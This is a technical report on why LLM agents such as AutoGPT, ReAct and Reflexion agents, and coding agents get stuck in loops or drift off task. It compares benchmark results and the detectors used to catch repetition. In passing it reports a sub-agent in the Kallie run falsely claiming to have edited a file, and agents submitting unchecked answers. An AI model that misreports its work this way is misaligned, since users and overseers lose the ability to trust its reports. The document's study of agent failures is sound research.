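Other users reported similar trouble. In *google search failed repeatedly*, insightful_clock approved twenty commands in advance on a hosted version of AutoGPT and came back to find that Google had returned nothing twenty times in a row. The forum post *AutoGPT stuck in brainstorming* describes an advertising agent that repeated its research or brainstorming steps more than twenty times. In the project's forum, *Welcome to AutoGPT Discussions!*, a user who had written a detailed project template had most difficulty getting the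 agent through it "without veering off course".

These accounts show that loops, stalls and derailments happened, but not how often. People are more likely to write about a run that failed memorably, and none of these reports includes a count of successful runs.

### What researchers measured

There were few measurements of AutoGPT. *AutoGen* (2023), a paper on a rival framework, reports that AutoGPT was considered for MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, and that getting it to follow the instructions was hard.

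*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) adapted AutoGPT's design to two simulated environments and measured how often the agent succeeded. In WebShop, the agent had to search a shop with more than a million items and buy one that matched a description. In ALFWorld, a household described in text, it had to find and use objects, for example by cleaning a bar of soap and putting it on the countertop. The agent had up to 20 steps for each of the 50 shopping tasks and up to 35 for each of the 134 household tasks.

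| Model | WebShop: bought something | WebShop: bought the right thing | ALFWorld: completed | ALFWorld: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68% | 24% | 58.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 12% | 86.6% | 7.5% |
| Claude | 96% | 14% | 79.1% | 8.2% |

A fourth model, Vicuna, could not produce replies in the required format and scored zero.

"Completed" appears to mean that the agent ended the task itself. If so, GPT-3.5 declared about 116 of the 134 household tasks finished and was right about 10. Wrongly declaring a task complete was therefore a bigger problem in this test than failing to recognise that a task was complete.

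The same figures give a rough upper bound on the number of runs that looped until the step limit. GPT-3.5 left about 18 household tasks unfinished and GPT-4 about 56, but some of those agents may have been searching slowly rather than looping. The counts are approximate because the published figures aren't fully consistent. For GPT-4, the paper reports that 63 per cent of completed household tasks were correct, but its other numbers imply 83 per cent.

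Yang and colleagues do not report how often loops occurred. Their appendix contains long runs of the same action, including dozens of trips to the same shelf, but these come from an agent trained by imitation that they used for comparison, not from AutoGPT.

The success rates are also uncertain. GPT-4's 24 per cent is 12 purchases out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 37 per cent. But the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ALFWorld, 10 successes against 65, is too large to explain by chance.

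### Fifteen commands from one run

*Kallie* (2023) is a log of an AutoGPT 0.3.0 run on 2 May. The agent, Kallie, was meant to be an AI research assistant. Its first goal was to review the literature and summarise relevant papers. Its other goals were to help with experiments, manage timelines, advise on methods and collaborate with researchers.

| Step | What the agent did | What came back |
|---|---|---|
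| 1 | Searched for the latest developments in AI | Eight news and trend pages |
| 2 | Saved the search snippets as its literature review | File written |
| 3 | Saved a design for testing an unnamed "new AI algorithm" | File written |
| 4 | Tried to tweet about collaboration | "Consumer key must be string or bytes, not NoneType" |
| 5 | Requested an analysis of a short function that averages numbers | GPT-4 "does not exist" |
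| 6 | Told a second agent to add "Hello, world!" to a file | The second agent reported success |
| 7 | Wrote tests for the averaging function | File written |
| 8 | Ran the tests | An error, because the function can't average an empty list |
| 9 | Submitted a corrected function for improvement | GPT-4 "does not exist" |
| 10 | Searched for recent research papers | Eight results, including a list of new papers |
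| 11 | Opened an index page of the journal *Nature* as if it were a paper | A one-sentence summary |
| 12 | Saved the sentence | File written |
| 13 | Tried to tweet the sentence | The same error as in step 4 |
| 14 | Started another agent and asked it for some code | A function for calculating factorials |
| 15 | Sent suggestions for improving the function | A revised function |

This was mainly a derailment. Nobody had asked for the averaging function, and after fifteen commands the agent had not opened any research papers. It gave a plausible reason for each step, such as that analysing code is an important part of AI research.

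The second agent's report of success in step 6 was almost certainly false. In the slightly earlier code that Abid copied, starting an agent meant sending a prompt to a language model and returning its text. The second agent had no commands, so it could not change a file.

### Why did it get stuck?

One explanation is that the agent no longer had a record of what it had tried. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the default limit for a prompt to GPT-3.5 was 4,000 tokens. According to Chen, AutoGPT included its earlier reasoning and actions only up to that limit. In the Kallie run, the eight commands between the two tweets come to roughly 3,000 tokens. With the instructions and room for a reply, they would nearly fill the prompt, so the first error may well have dropped out of it before the agent tried again.

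But forgetting doesn't explain Corin's second run, where the agent chose do_nothing twice in a row, nor does it explain well why an agent would fetch the same article twice in a row. In both cases, the previous attempt should still have been in the prompt.

Poor error messages are another likely cause. The message about the consumer key meant that the user had not supplied the password-like codes AutoGPT needed to use Twitter. The settings file left these codes blank by default, but the message mentioned neither Twitter nor the settings. Chen describes agents that tried to open a tweet, got the error "403: Unauthorized" and did not realise that they might need to log in. A clearer message would not always have been enough. "GPT-4 does not exist" was at least easier to interpret as a reason to avoid that model, but four steps later the agent chose another command that depended on GPT-4.

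Some information never reached the model that needed it. In one example from the forum post *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, the main agent gave a second agent a job without the results of the previous step. To remedy this, the developer added a field for those results to the command.

A language model may also tend to repeat text already in its prompt. Yang and colleagues saw this when they added suggestions from the imitation-trained agent, which often got stuck itself. In one task, GPT-3.5 had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. Without suggestions, it looked at shelf 2 and moved on to shelf 3. With the suggestion "go to shelf 2", it went back to shelf 2, although its last attempt there had returned "Nothing happens". Its self-criticism was that it had not been thorough enough the first time.

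With these suggestions, GPT-3.5's success rate in ALFWorld fell from 7.5 to 3 per cent, while GPT-4's rose slightly. This is only indirect evidence about ordinary loops, because the action appeared in the prompt as a recommendation, whereas an agent's history only records that the agent took it. In the example, a program could have prevented one repeat with a simple check against the prompt's list of actions available at that moment, which didn't include going to shelf 2.

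The agent program itself may have caused some repetition. In the code that Abid copied, the program kept the latest command in a variable and did not clear it before the next cycle. If the program could not extract anything usable from the model's next reply, it kept the old command and either ran it again or offered it to the user for approval. This is inferred from the code, and it may have happened rarely.

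The maintainers mostly blamed the model, the prompt and the memory. In their bug-report form, they warned that problems might be due to the limitations of GPT-3.5, and in the notice at the start of the Kallie log, they attributed most remaining issues to "limitations in prompt generation and the memory system". Yang and colleagues' results support blaming the model, since GPT-4 did far better with the same design. According to a comment in the copied code, the main cycle was hard-coded to use GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 was listed in the settings as the "smart" model.

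### Five checks on the Kallie run

A precondition check could have detected the first failed command before it ran. Sending a tweet required a consumer key, and the program could have checked its settings for one at step 4 or even at startup. The check would have identified exactly what was missing, and the program could then have asked the user for the key or removed the command from the list. Either response would have changed what the agent could do next. A test request to GPT-4 would have prevented the failures in steps 5 and 9. But steps 2 and 6 would have passed a precondition check, because nothing stopped those commands from running.

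An effect check would have caught the failure in step 6 if it had looked in the file for "Hello, world!" instead of relying on the second agent's report. It would not have explained the failure, and a retry would probably have produced another false report. The agent could have recovered by writing the file itself, as it had in steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is harder to check because the command had its expected effect. The file existed and contained the intended text, but the text did not summarise any papers, and a monitor would have had to assess what the text was about to detect this.

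A kernel check could not work back from the goals, because keeping someone up to date is never finished and so has no end condition to test. If the user had instead asked for a file summarising five papers, the kernel for writing the file would have required the agent to have the contents of five papers. The check would have failed at step 2 and sent the agent back to look for them. An executive like PLANEX would also have avoided the averaging function, because no step towards the summaries would have needed it.

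With the same clearer goal, a progress check could have counted the papers the agent had opened. If the limit had been five commands without a new paper, the check would have raised an alarm after step 5. The alarm would not have identified the problem, and replanning, the usual response, would have added little because AutoGPT already wrote a new plan at every step. The alarm would have helped only if the program had also reported to the model that it had used five commands and opened no papers.

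A repetition check that compared commands and their arguments would never have fired, because no two of the fifteen were identical (even the tweets had different texts). A check that compared only command names and errors would have fired at step 13. Blocking tweets at that point would have been right, since rewording them could not fix the missing key, but the agent had already been off course for most of the run. A check on errors alone would have fired at step 9, when the message about GPT-4 came back. Blocking both code commands would have been right, and the agent could still have saved its corrected function, which was already complete in the failed request.

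A user was also watching, and approved the first six commands one at a time, including the tweet and the second agent's pointless task, then approved later ones in batches of five. Approval let the user stop a bad command, but it didn't specify what the command should achieve or record whether it did.

### Replanning with an unreliable planner

Fikes and colleagues had rejected replanning after every action as too slow. A language model could write a plan in seconds, so AutoGPT could replan this often. But the original idea of replanning after every action assumed that the planner's plans would reach the goal if the world model was right.

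Constant replanning leads steadily to the goal if the planner is good enough. For example, if the planner always finds a shortest plan and every action works as described, each action brings the agent one step closer. After the first action of a six-action plan, the remaining five still form a valid plan, so the planner will return a new plan of at most five actions.

STRIPS did not guarantee the shortest plan, and its proofs that a plan would work are not quite enough for an agent that replans constantly. A traveller who makes a new plan at every street corner can walk towards the station, then the taxi rank, then back towards the station, taking the first step of a workable plan each time. PLANEX avoided this problem by keeping its plan.

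AutoGPT had neither safeguard. Its plans were lists of phrases such as "Review the results", with no preconditions, effects or proof that they would achieve the goal. It also wasn't committed to them. At step 9 of the Kallie run, the plan was to correct the function and rerun the tests, but after one command failed, the next plan was about a literature review.

### Later versions

Many observers expected quick improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AutoGPT*, thought the need to watch for loops was easy to fix, and Chen wrote that loops "should be easy to detect". Chen suggested that once a loop was detected, the agent should be able to change its set of actions, which would have helped with the missing Twitter key. They were right about an agent that repeatedly fetches the same article, but the Kallie run's loop would have been harder to detect because its repeated failures came from different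 commands.

The project spent much of the summer rebuilding the program. According to the release notes from Significant Gravitas, version 0.4.0 removed the built-in tweet command, which users could replace with a plugin, and deprecated several external databases for the agent's memory. Shorten and Hwang (2023), in *Giving Auto-GPT Long-Term Memory with Weaviate*, had explained in April how to connect one of these databases, and in June they added a note that AutoGPT had temporarily dropped support for such databases during the rewrite. According to the Auto-GPT announcement, version 0.4.3 added parts of the new design and a command for replacing text within a file, so an agent no longer had to rewrite a whole file to change one line.

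Version 0.4.4 again made GPT-4 the default for choosing commands, after OpenAI made the model generally available (Significant Gravitas, *Releases*). Judging by Yang and colleagues' figures, the switch probably improved the agent's success more than the other changes did, but it also raised the cost of each step.

AutoGPT still exists in 2026, but in 2024 its developers shifted their focus to a platform where users build agents by connecting ready-made blocks in a visual editor. They kept the original program under the name AutoGPT Classic. On the new platform, the user sets the order of the steps in advance, so the software can move to the next step without a language model writing a new plan.

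## ReAct and Reflexion in a simulated household

Nobody had described what each of AutoGPT's commands should achieve, so a monitor had little to compare their results with. ALFWorld, the simulated household where Yang and colleagues tested AutoGPT's design, avoids this problem. Its text games store every fact about the household as a logical statement, much as Shakey's world model did, and define each action by the statements it changes. Researchers tested two influential agent designs in ALFWorld, ReAct in 2022 and Reflexion in 2023.

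### Chores as logical statements

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns ALFRED, a set of chores in simulated three-dimensional rooms, into text games. The player types commands such as "go to desk 1" or "take mug 1 from desk 1", and the game replies with a sentence or two. In the six types of task, the player has to put an object somewhere, do the same with two objects, examine an object under a lamp, or clean, heat or cool an object before putting it away. Most tests use 134 games set in rooms that don't appear in the training games.

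The text game stores its state in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. A state might contain the statements that the player is at the microwave, the microwave is closed, and a mug is inside it. Opening the microwave replaces "closed" with "open". The game uses Fast Downward, a classical planning system, to keep the state up to date.

The player sees much less than this. The first message lists the furniture but not what is in or on it, and later replies cover only the last command and the player's current location. If a command fails, the reply is "Nothing happens", without a reason. The player gets the same reply to a command that changes nothing, such as going to a desk when already there.

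Shridhar's own agent, BUTLER, a neural network trained to imitate an expert program, got stuck when it received this reply. BUTLER normally chose the most probable command, and because a failure gave it no useful information, it tended to choose the same command again. Shridhar and colleagues therefore made BUTLER respond to each failure by generating alternative commands and trying up to five, most probable first, until one worked. This raised its success rate on the 134 games from 22 to 37 per cent. The method does not diagnose the failure. It works better when a slightly different command will succeed, as with a misspelt object name, than when the object is in another room.

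### Thoughts between commands

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a language model write thoughts between its commands. A thought doesn't affect the game, but it joins the history the model receives at the next step. In a thought, the model might note that one part of the task is finished, or that a lamp is likely to be on a desk. The model was Google's PaLM-540B, and each prompt contained two worked examples of the same type of task.

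The researchers tried six versions of the prompt. On average the agent completed 57 per cent of the 134 games, with 71 per cent for the best version and 48 per cent for the worst. When they removed the thoughts from the examples, the best version reached only 45 per cent. Without thoughts, the model often lost track of the state of the game. In one run it tried to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one, then kept issuing commands as if the shaker were there.

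*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) questions whether the thoughts themselves made the difference. It attributes the success mainly to the close similarity between the examples and the task. In its experiments, small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, could make the agent perform worse.

ReAct agents also looped. The evidence comes mostly from a different test, HotpotQA, in which the agent searches Wikipedia to answer questions that draw on more than one article. Yao and colleagues labelled a sample of right and wrong answers by hand. They attributed 47 per cent of the failures to reasoning errors and 23 per cent to searches that found nothing useful. In another 29 per cent, the answer was right but did not match the expected wording. The reasoning errors included a frequent pattern in which the model got stuck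 repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. The paper gives no separate figure for this pattern, so loops account for at most 47 per cent of the failures.

Yao and colleagues suspected that the cause was greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token, but they left testing this to future work. BUTLER's trouble had a similar source.

The ReAct paper did test a fallback for agents that ran too long. If ReAct had no answer after seven steps, the program stopped searching Wikipedia, had the model reason through the question 21 times from memory, and took the most common answer. Stopping at seven lost little, since runs of that length made up only 0.84 per cent of the correct ones. ReAct alone answered 27.4 per cent of the questions correctly, and the combination answered 35.1 per cent. Most of this gain came from the second method, which scored 33.4 per cent by itself. The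 fallback is still more useful than a bare step limit, because the program tries another method after stopping.

### Reflexion's rule for giving up

An ALFWorld game can signal that the player has finished, but it never signals that the player is stuck. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, added a rule for this to a ReAct agent. The program ends a trial in either of two cases:

- The agent has carried out the same action and received the same response for more than three cycles.
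- The agent has taken more than 30 actions in the current game.

The model then writes a reflection on what went wrong. The program resets the game and starts a new trial with up to three of the latest reflections in the prompt. In the comparison runs, the program reset the game and tried again without a reflection.

The first part of the rule checks for repetition, taking results into account. Read literally, it fires at the fourth identical attempt. An agent that alternates between two commands does not trigger it and continues until the second part applies. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) describes such loops in ALFWorld, in agents based on diffusion language models, which generate text differently from GPT or PaLM. The limit of 30 could end a sensible search too early, since Yao and colleagues report that some games have more than 50 locations and can take even an expert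 program more than 50 steps.

With reflections, the agent solved 130 of the 134 games (97 per cent) over 12 trials. Without them, its success rate was about 22 percentage points lower and stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. The 97 per cent is not comparable with ReAct's 71 per cent because the agent had many attempts at each game. The runs without reflections also improved at first, so part of the benefit came from starting again.

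A robot can rarely reset its surroundings. If an agent in the simulated household puts a mug in the wrong drawer, the reset undoes the mistake, whereas Shakey had to continue from wherever its mistakes had left the boxes.

In a published example of what a reflection can contribute, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picks up a mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stands, and then starts looking for the lamp. It tries to go to desk 1, but nothing happens because it is already there. It then goes to desk 2, which has no lamp, decides that it has found the lamp, and tries twice to use it. The trial fails.

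In its reflection, the model writes that it should have found the lamp before the mug. This is wrong, because the agent could have used the lamp as soon as it picked up the mug. But the reflection also records that the lamp is on desk 1, and this is enough for the agent to succeed in the second trial, where it goes straight to the desk, takes the mug and turns on the lamp.

The repetition check did not end the first trial, since the agent had tried the lamp only twice. Shinn and colleagues attribute the trial's end to "inefficient planning", their term for exceeding 30 actions. A precondition check with access to the game's state would have caught the error at the first attempt, because the agent was at the wrong desk.

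Many of the failures without reflections were also errors about the state. The agent believed it was holding an object when it was not, then took a long series of actions that depended on it. The game has an "inventory" command that lists what the player is carrying, so a program could have checked after each attempt to pick something up. Shinn and colleagues instead left the model to find the mistake after the trial had failed, and they report that reflections eliminated almost all of these failures.

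Reflection helped less in other settings. In the online shop WebShop, the researchers stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were unhelpful. They concluded that the method could not solve tasks that need very varied exploration. They also separated detection from reflection in an experiment with 50 difficult programming problems:

| What the agent could use | Problems solved |
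|---|---|
| Neither tests nor reflections | 60% |
| Tests only | 60% |
| Reflections only | 52% |
| Tests and reflections | 68% |

Tests detected errors but did not improve the programs on their own. Reflections without tests may have done harm, because the model kept changing programs that were already correct. Each difference is four problems, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the case of the soccer robot that detected every failed kick and kept kicking.

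### Current models in the household

Recent results on the text games vary widely. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), a ReAct agent using the small open model Gemma 4 26B solved 20 per cent of the games on the first attempt. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, an older and smaller model, solved 98 per cent after it was trained for the games. The table compares these results with the original ReAct agent's average.

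| Task | Games | PaLM-540B, ReAct | Gemma 4 26B, ReAct | Llama-3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one object away | 24 | 65% | 96% | 100% |
| Examine under a lamp | 18 | 55% | 0% | 100% |
| Clean and put away | 31 | 39% | 0% | 100% |
| Heat and put away | 23 | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Cool and put away | 21 | 76% | 0% | 100% |
| Put two objects away | 17 | 24% | 24% | 82% |
| All | 134 | 57% | 20% | 98% |

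Gemma was very good at finding and moving a single object, so its zeros suggest that it did not know how to use the lamp, sink, microwave or fridge in the game. The agent program can supply some of this knowledge. In *HarnessX* (2026), changes to the program alone raised ALFWorld success by 44 percentage points for the small model Qwen3.5-9B and by 11 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A stronger model may not need written thoughts. In *SGG-ReflAct* (2026), GPT-4o completed 78 per cent of the games without them.

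Loops remain common in weaker agents. *SkillDAG* (2026) classifies 46 failures from 140 games played with the model MiniMax-M2.7. In 32 of these failures, or 23 per cent of all games, the agent kept issuing commands that changed nothing, most often on objects that were elsewhere. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), a model trained by imitation tried to put a cloth in the same cabinet more than 30 times.

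The original ALFRED rooms, where the agent works from images, are a harder test. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current models on 40 tasks from ALFRED and ALFWorld. Gemini 4 Argon completed 30 and Astra 29, while the three open-weight models completed between four and eight each.

### A mug that isn't on the table

The following example is constructed, though it resembles the run with the missing pepper shaker. An agent has to put a clean mug on a shelf. Its world model places the mug on the table, but the mug is really in a cupboard. The plan is:

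1. Go to the table.
2. Take the mug from the table.
3. Go to the sink.
4. Clean the mug.
5. Go to the shelf.
6. Put the mug on the shelf.

To take the mug, the agent must be at the table with an empty hand, and the mug must be on the table. To clean the mug, the agent must be holding it at the sink, and to put it down, the agent must be holding it at the shelf. The triangle table, built the same way as Shakey's, puts each statement in the column of the action that supplies it and the row of the action that needs it. It leaves out permanent facts, such as that the mug is washable.

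| Row | 0: start | 1: go to table | 2: take | 3: go to sink | 4: clean | 5: go to shelf | 6: put |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: go to table | | | | | | | |
| 2: take | Mug on table; hand empty | At table | | | | | |
| 3: go to sink | | | | | | | |
| 4: clean | | | Holding mug | At sink | | | |
| 5: go to shelf | | | | | | | |
| 6: put | | | Holding mug | | | At shelf | |
| 7: goal | | | | | Mug clean | | Mug on shelf |

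Kernel 1 contains the conditions that the mug is on the table and the hand is empty. Kernel 2 adds the condition that the agent is at the table. Kernel 3 contains only the condition that the agent is holding the mug, because later actions will produce everything else the plan needs.

At first, kernel 1 is the highest kernel that is true in the model, so the agent goes to the table. The game replies that a bowl and a fork are on it. If the program turned this reply into statements, its model would no longer have the mug on the table, and a precondition check would prevent the next action. Suppose instead that the program records only the agent's new location.

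The agent tries to take the mug, and nothing happens. The action should have put the mug in its hand, so an effect check detects this first failure. A program can run a crude version of this check by searching for the words "Nothing happens". *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2025) uses this method to count invalid commands, although the words can also follow a harmless command.

If the effect check changes nothing in the model, PLANEX's rule leads back to the same command. The scan starts at kernel 7, where the statement that the mug is clean is false. That statement is in column 4, so the scan drops to kernel 4. There, the statement that the agent is holding the mug is false. It is in column 2, so the scan drops to kernel 2. In the model, the agent is still at the table with an empty hand, and the mug is there. Kernel 2 therefore counts as true, and PLANEX orders the agent to take the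 mug again. Every later scan goes the same way.

Now suppose the program removes "mug on table" from the model after the first failure. The next scan drops to kernel 2 as before, but finds a false statement in column 0. No kernel can be true, so PLANEX calls for a new plan. If the model also records that the mug is in the cupboard, the planner can produce a plan to go there, open the door and take the mug. Once the agent has the mug, kernel 3 is true, and the agent can resume the old plan by going to the sink.

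| Check | When it fires | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition check, using the reply on arrival | Before the first attempt | The mug is not on the table |
| Effect check | After the first attempt | The agent is not holding the mug |
| Kernel check, model uncorrected | Never | Nothing |
| Kernel check, model corrected after the first attempt | Before the second attempt | No remaining part of the plan can work |
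| Reflexion's repetition rule | After the fourth attempt | The same action has had the same result |

Shakey would probably have avoided this loop, because its routines recorded what they saw when they arrived. A language-model agent also receives the reply, and a good model will usually look elsewhere. But in a plain ReAct program, no code stops the model from trying to take a mug that the last reply did not mention.

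### Finding the right statement to correct

In the mug example, the wrong statement was easy to remove because the writer knew which one it was. "Nothing happens" is consistent with an error in any of the three preconditions for taking the mug. The agent's hand might be full, or the agent might not be at the table.

A run in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) shows how this can mislead an agent. The task was to put a clean cloth on the countertop. The agent picked up a hand towel and could not clean it. Later it found a cloth on the countertop but could not take it because it was still holding the towel. A program that responded by deleting the cloth's location would have sent the agent away from the object it needed. The program could have used the "inventory" command to find that the hand was full, and a planner could then have added a step to put the towel down.

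Some loops contain no failed actions. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* includes a run in which the agent has to look at a pencil under a lamp. It reaches the desk with the pencil on it, then examines the desk at least five times in a row and gets the same list of objects each time. Examining a desk is supposed to return a list of objects, so an effect check would pass every time. A kernel check would help. The agent is at the desk with an empty hand and the pencil is there, so PLANEX would go straight to taking the pencil.

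*ARLArena* (2026) reports that agents that fail at ALFWorld often spend a long time moving between places and relatively little time handling objects. This pattern is less obvious because the commands may all be different and work. Only a record of the places already searched would distinguish it from a careful search.

### Plans for objects in unknown places

The worked example gave the planner a location for the mug, but ALFWorld agents start without knowing where objects are. STRIPS could not have made a complete plan without a location, because taking an object requires knowing where it is. If the world model were corrected and contained no other location for the mug, PLANEX would request a new plan and the planner would find none. The loop would end without the agent finding the mug, which would still be in the cupboard.

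The plan therefore needs sensing steps. The agent can list all the places in the room, then go to each in turn, open it if necessary, record its contents and cross it off. In the bedroom from the Reflexion example, the list would have 18 entries. Each search either finds the object or shortens the list, so the process must end as long as every action works. The length of the list also provides a way to check progress. If it hasn't shrunk after a few commands and the agent still hasn't found the object, something is wrong.

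The monitor's statements would also be less reliable outside the text games. Shridhar and colleagues moved BUTLER from text to the three-dimensional rooms without further training. In unfamiliar rooms, it completed 35 per cent of the tasks as text games, but 10 per cent when it had to recognise objects in images and navigate. With perfect recognition and navigation it completed 26 per cent, so errors in these two abilities caused most of the loss. The rest came partly from physical facts that the text omits. For example, a large pot always fits into a small microwave in the text game, so a kernel based on the game's rules would be wrong about whether it fits in a real kitchen.

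A monitor with correct observations could still miss a mistake about the goal. On one ALFRED task, Huang and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model cleaned a bar of soap and placed it in "Bathtub", when the task required "BathtubBasin", the part that holds the water. The model stopped with one of three goal conditions met. Each action had worked, so an effect check would have found no error. A kernel check would have detected the mistake only if its last row contained the goal as the game defined it. If the program had taken the goal from the model's own plan, the kernel would have been true and the monitor would have reported success. Gemini 3.8 Flash initially put the soap in the same wrong place, then moved it to the basin and completed the task.

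## Coding agents and the detection of repeated tool calls

A coding agent usually gets more informative feedback than a player in ALFWorld, where every failed command produces the same two words. When a command fails, the computer normally returns an error message and a nonzero exit code (zero means success). A project's tests can also show whether a change worked. Even so, coding agents have repeated failed actions often enough that several agent programs now detect this repetition.

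### How often agents repeat themselves

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared a November 2023 version of GPT-4 with o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. Its researchers took a random sample of failed runs and assigned each one a single cause.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
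| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Repetition fell from 39 per cent of failures to 6 per cent, a drop too large to explain by chance. But o1 succeeded at more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones, and models may fail at harder tasks for different reasons. The two models also ran in different agent programs. GPT-4's program carried out each command the model chose. The program for o1 had the model propose six commands at every step, three that followed its current plan and three that ignored it, then ran the one with the best score. A model that has to keep producing alternatives to its plan is less likely to repeat a failed command, so some of the improvement may have come from the program.

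In half of its failed runs, o1 gave up too early and submitted an answer that was nonsensical or that it had not checked. A repetition check would not have detected these stalls.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a set of long programming tasks, suggests that getting stuck had become very rare, though the evidence is weak. GPT-5 read the records of failed runs, including its own, and assigned each a single cause. Among runs that ended without a submitted solution, it classified 1.0 per cent of GPT-5's and none of GPT-4o's as stuck. It attributed 96.4 per cent of GPT-5's and all of GPT-4o's to incorrect tool use, a category that could easily include agents repeating the same bad call. In earlier work, automated labels of this kind agreed with human ones 87 per cent of the time, which is too imprecise to measure a category of 1 per cent.

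Researchers who count repeated tool calls directly get much higher figures. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as looping if the agent even once repeats a tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, looped in 29.0 per cent of runs on CodeGym, a set of artificial tasks that require long sequences of tool calls. This figure is not comparable with METR's, because it includes successful runs and runs in which the repeat did little harm.

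An agent can also loop even when it is good at choosing tools. In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), the model Jev-1.13.0 picked the right tool in all 200 cases on a test of tool choice alone. When it had to complete whole tasks, it took the same action in the same state three or more times in 44 of 134 ALFWorld games and 64 of 100 MapReader tasks. Such repeats made up 88 per cent of all its steps in the MapReader tasks it failed.

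### Forgotten calls and ignored ones

AutoGPT may have repeated failed commands because the earlier attempts were no longer in its prompt. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation on Qwen3-8B. They took 300 histories from CodeGym runs, each cut off just before the agent's next action, and made two versions of each. One version included the latest tool call and its result, and the other left them out. The model repeated that call in 3.3 per cent of samples with the record and 48.8 per cent without it.

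Many agent programs now shorten long histories by having a model summarise the older parts, which can remove such records. The share of looping runs rose from 29.0 to 57.3 per cent when the program summarised any history longer than 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7 per cent with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Three Gemini models also looped more with summaries, but that comparison is less reliable because it compares all the runs with full histories to only those runs long enough to need a summary, and longer runs have more chances to repeat something.

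The model looped in 29.0 per cent of runs even with its full history available, so forgetting does not fully explain the loops. When the history was summarised, a quarter of the runs repeated a call that still appeared word for word in the prompt. Adding a list of every action the agent had tried did not solve the problem.

In one CodeGym task, the agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds an unvisited server, and another marks a server as visited. The agent found a server, then ran the search twice more without marking the server, so it got the same coordinates each time.

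A repetition check would have fired at the second search. A precondition check could have fired at the same step and identified the missing action, if the search tool's description had included the requirement that the agent first mark the last server it found. A planner with this description would have added the marking step. The tool had no such description, so only the model could work out what to do next.

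### Detectors in agent programs

Early coding agents often got stuck while editing files. *SWE-agent* (2024) classifies the "edit loop", in which the agent makes one failing edit after another, as a separate type of failure. An agent that had made four edits in a row, or scrolled down a file four times in a row, typically continued doing so.

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a detector that, according to Chen and colleagues, classifies the agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. Reflexion uses a similar rule to end a trial.

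OpenDev, the terminal agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, checks for three calls with the same fingerprint among the latest 20, ignoring their results. Its developer, Nghi Bui, added the detector after seeing agents repeatedly make the same tool call, for example to read a file that did not exist. OpenDev already had a step limit and a counter for consecutive reads, but Bui found both too coarse. They reacted to repeated use of the same type of tool regardless of its arguments, and only after many more steps.

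When the detector fires, OpenDev skips the call and adds a warning to the history that the agent should try a different approach. If the agent makes the same call again, the program stops and asks the user whether to allow it. Permission covers one more call, and a refusal adds further guidance for the model. Bui's reason for the second stage is that a model can ignore a warning but cannot get past a halt. (The pseudocode in the paper leaves out the warning and goes straight to the pause.)

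Two other programs look for similar calls as well as identical ones. *AgentLoop* (2026) checks the similarity of successive calls, and of their results, against set thresholds. *CANDID* (2026) is for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where two clicks a few pixels apart may hit the same button. It first uses a simple rule to compare the proposed action with recent ones. If the rule finds a pattern, CANDID sends the model the task, a screenshot and the recent actions, and asks whether the agent is in a loop.

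### Testing the rules on a debugging run

The simplest rule, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, raises an alarm when the same fingerprint appears twice within a window of *W* steps. In the following invented run, an agent is fixing a program that handles dates, and *W* is 5.

| Step | Call | Result | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run all tests | 2 of 40 fail | No |
| 2 | Open dates.py | Contents of the file | No |
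| 3 | Edit dates.py | Saved | No |
| 4 | Run all tests | 1 of 40 fails | Yes, a false one |
| 5 | Open settings.yaml | File not found | No |
| 6 | Open settings.yaml | File not found | Yes, a true one |
| 7 | Run the leap-year test | Expected 29, got 28 | No |
| 8 | Run it with detailed output | Expected 29, got 28 | No |
| 9 | Run it with brief output | Expected 29, got 28 | No, a miss |
| 10 | Run it without colours | Expected 29, got 28 | No, a miss |

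The rule correctly raises an alarm at step 6, because nothing since step 5 could have created the file. Its alarm at step 4 is false, because the agent has edited the code and needs to know whether the edit worked. At step 8 the agent might reasonably hope for more detail, but steps 9 and 10 can't add anything. The rule doesn't flag them because each call has slightly different arguments.

Comparing results as well as calls would remove the false alarm at step 4, where the number of failures has changed. In the CodeGym runs, 29.9 per cent of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls returned something new, and this rose to 69.8 per cent after Chen and colleagues trained the model to avoid loops. A detector that compares only calls would therefore be wrong more often about the improved model, because most of that model's remaining repeats have a purpose.

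Comparing results has weaknesses too. If the edit at step 3 had not helped, the tests would have given the same result, yet the agent would have learned that its fix was wrong. Test output often includes the time taken, so two runs that fail in the same way may not match exactly.

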